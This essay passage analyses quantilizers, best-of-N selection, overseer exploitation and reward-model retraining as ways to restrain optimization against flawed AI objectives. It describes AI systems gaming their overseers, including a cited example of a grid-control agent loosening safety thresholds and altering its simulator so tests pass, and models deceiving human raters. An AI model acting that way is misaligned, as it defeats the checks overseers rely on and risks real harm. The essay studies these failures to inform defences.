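A stricter form of restraint limits how much more likely any single action can become than it is under a trusted base policy, such as a record of how people do a task. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the base policy's best actions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ ranks the actions by score, keeps the top tenth, and chooses among them in the proportions in which people take them.

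Keeping a fraction $q$ of the base policy and scaling it up to a total of 100% multiplies each remaining action's probability by $1/q$. The probability $Q(a)$ that the quantilizer takes action $a$ is therefore at most $\pi_0(a)/q$, where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. If $c(a)$ is the harm that $a$ does, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, the guarantee is:

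| Fraction kept, $q$ | Highest possible rate of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the base policy) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | no guarantee |

The worst case is that every disastrous action is in the top fraction. The derivation doesn't depend on how the actions are scored, so the bound holds even if an adversary controls the scores. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would give the one-in-a-million answer at most once in 100,000 tries on average, however highly the reward model scored it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

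Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the $N$ answers is, so choosing from ten answers makes harm at most ten times as likely as sampling one. This bound no longer holds once developers train the model to produce the high-scoring answers directly.

Tests of less extreme selection have had mixed results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gave simulated agents misleading rewards, such as one that paid a hopping robot for leaning forward. Agents that maximized this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimizers in all three tasks. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

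Another approach softens best-of-N by spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection from 75 candidate actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, so too much restraint is a drawback even when the only goal is safe behaviour.

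### An adversary can corrupt the base policy

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the base policy rarely does harm. The online post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Without an assumption like this, no strategy can guarantee good performance.

An adversary can break the assumption by choosing the input. Suppose the base policy is a language model, and a manipulative prompt raises its rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. The guarantee then allows harmful answers up to half the time with $q = 0.1$, and there is no guarantee with $q = 0.01$. Base models are a poor choice of base policy because they defer to claims in a prompt even before any tuning.

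The guarantee depends on how well the base policy behaves in the situations an adversary can create. For example, a Go program could pick from the top tenth of the moves that strong human players would make. If those players overlook a threatened ring once in 10,000 such positions, the program will do so at most once in 1,000, however badly its own network evaluates rings. The bound would be useless with KataGo's own policy as the base, because that policy already makes this mistake. The human base policy would be safer here, but a program limited to moves that people might play could lose some of its superhuman strength.

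Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 10% under the base policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a serious limitation for AI agents that take many steps on each task.

### When the system in training is the attacker

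Attacks can also come from the system being trained. FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, considers a strong system whose training signal comes from a weaker *overseer*, such as a reward model. Training rewards anything that raises the score the overseer gives, including exploiting the overseer's mistakes. This can happen without intent, because simple optimization algorithms are good at finding a network's errors. If overseers remain as easy to fool as today's networks, harder training will produce a system that satisfies the overseer without doing what people want.

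The essay therefore recommends steering optimization away from inputs that might fool the overseer. It rates the risk as high for RLHF, where the overseer's score is the training goal, and lower for imitation, where the goal is to match human examples. But imitation reaches only about human-level performance. An intermediate proposal, *iterated distillation and amplification*, starts with an imitator, lets it consult copies of itself on harder problems, and trains a new model on the results. The imitator has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail, although one bad answer could still corrupt everything built on it.

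Developers can also end up optimizing a system against a safety test that plays no part in training, by retraining until it passes. The FAR.AI essay predicts that companies will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system that fails one check, and will adjust the training and try again. If ten versions are all unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

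*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument for restraint. It shows that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes does worse than an untrained one, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In the paper's example, an agent that runs software for a power grid earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An untrained agent would not be competent enough to do either.

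Marklund and colleagues also prove that, even with little information about people's values, optimizing some objective to a limited degree will give better results than no training, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Developers cannot use the theorem to find the right degree of optimization. The argument that safe objectives need so much information assumes that knowing how people value one kind of outcome gives no information about how they value another. Real reward models generalize between similar cases, though not reliably, so the argument may be too pessimistic.

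### Can the overseer keep up?

One reply to the FAR.AI argument is that developers can retrain the overseer, such as a reward model, during training. When a model starts to exploit the reward model, the exploits appear in its answers, people rate those answers badly, and the next reward model learns from the ratings. On this view, the reward model needs to be accurate only about the answers the current model is likely to give, rather than withstand every possible attack. Its weaknesses mean that developers need more human feedback, but they don't make training fail.

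The curves fitted by Gao and colleagues support part of this reply. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and retrain the reward model before each one, the predicted gain in quality from retraining is

$$b\,d\log k$$

This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Going from one reward model to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen, so each further improvement takes many more rounds of feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulation. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem did not disappear. The most robust method restarted from the original model each time, which kept the policy from carrying over habits it had learned by exploiting earlier reward models but also left it less freedom to optimize.

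Retraining also depends on people noticing the exploit. They may miss it if the model has learned to deceive them, or if it finds exploits faster than they can rate its answers. Repeatedly defending KataGo against known attacks made it harder to beat but left it open to many other ring attacks, and retrained reward models could have the same problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system's own safety properties must withstand a worst-case adversary. Some argue that an agent which picks the plan with the highest estimated value will tend to pick plans whose value it has overestimated. Its planning then exploits errors in its own values as an attacker would, even if nobody intends an attack. Others reply that an agent with roughly correct values has no reason to look for plans that exploit the flaws in them. People rarely plan that way, and an agent could also reuse methods that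 have worked before and avoid plans that merely look good. On this view, a system actively trying to break its own safeguards has already gone wrong in a way that more robust safeguards would not fix.

The answer probably depends on how widely the agent searches and how much it trusts its own estimates. But the dispute is about threats from inside the system. A chatbot or web agent open to the public faces people who are looking for its worst failure, so whichever side is right, developers need a worst-case standard for manipulation by outsiders.

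### What restraint costs

Limiting optimization can make a system easier to manipulate if the optimization was protecting it. KataGo was easier to beat when it used less search, and OpenAI's reasoning models were easier to manipulate when they had less time to reason. A company that reduced search or reasoning time to avoid "too much optimization" would have helped attackers.

Limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point can also limit safety training, because the limit applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests and its developers want it to refuse 99.9%. Reaching that rate takes a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the base model on those requests. With a limit of 1 nat on each request, the model could refuse only about 56%.

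Restraint also makes systems less capable, which matters more when competitors don't hold back. Making a system robust lowers its performance, a loss the FAR.AI essay compares to a tax. One leading method for making image classifiers provably resistant to small changes reached 84% accuracy on unaltered images in 2022, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. A company that accepted a similar delay could lose its users to a less careful rival, and the public would then be no safer. Common rules would reduce this problem, but they would need a measure of optimization pressure that works across training methods, and KL divergence is not one.

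Developers can reduce these drawbacks by restraining a system only where its score is unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that the reward model is uncertain about, then picks the highest-scoring answer, so optimization stays strong for familiar kinds of answer and weakens for unfamiliar ones. This changes the specification instead of limiting how far the policy can move, and it works only if the uncertainty estimate is itself hard to exploit.

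### Which evidence would decide?

A developer could compare restraint with a better specification by training four versions of one system, using light and heavy training on both the original specification and a corrected one. Each version would then face an attack refitted to it on the same budget. The table shows two made-up outcomes for the corrected specification:

| Specification | Attack success, light training | Attack success, heavy training |
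|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 35% |
| Corrected, outcome A | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected, outcome B | 19% | 34% |

In outcome A, heavy training on the original specification makes the system easier to attack, but heavy training on the corrected version protects it. This result favours correcting the specification and training hard. Outcome B favours restraint, at least until someone finds a correction that works. The comparison should also include kinds of attack that the developers didn't use in making the correction, because a narrow fix could produce outcome A against familiar attacks and outcome B against new ones.

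Poker comes closest to a complete test of this kind, and there a better specification worked better than limiting optimization. Training against an unrestricted opponent reduced exploitability far more than stopping training at the best moment did. But poker researchers could compute the best possible attack and train against it. Where developers can't do that, the case for limiting optimization is stronger if attacks refitted to the system succeed more often as training continues, if each correction stops only the attacks it was designed for, and if a single failure would do irreversible harm.

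If attacks succeed about equally often at every level of training, neither reducing nor increasing optimization addresses the weakness. The developer would do better to limit what the system can do when someone manipulates it, for instance by requiring a person to approve its payments.
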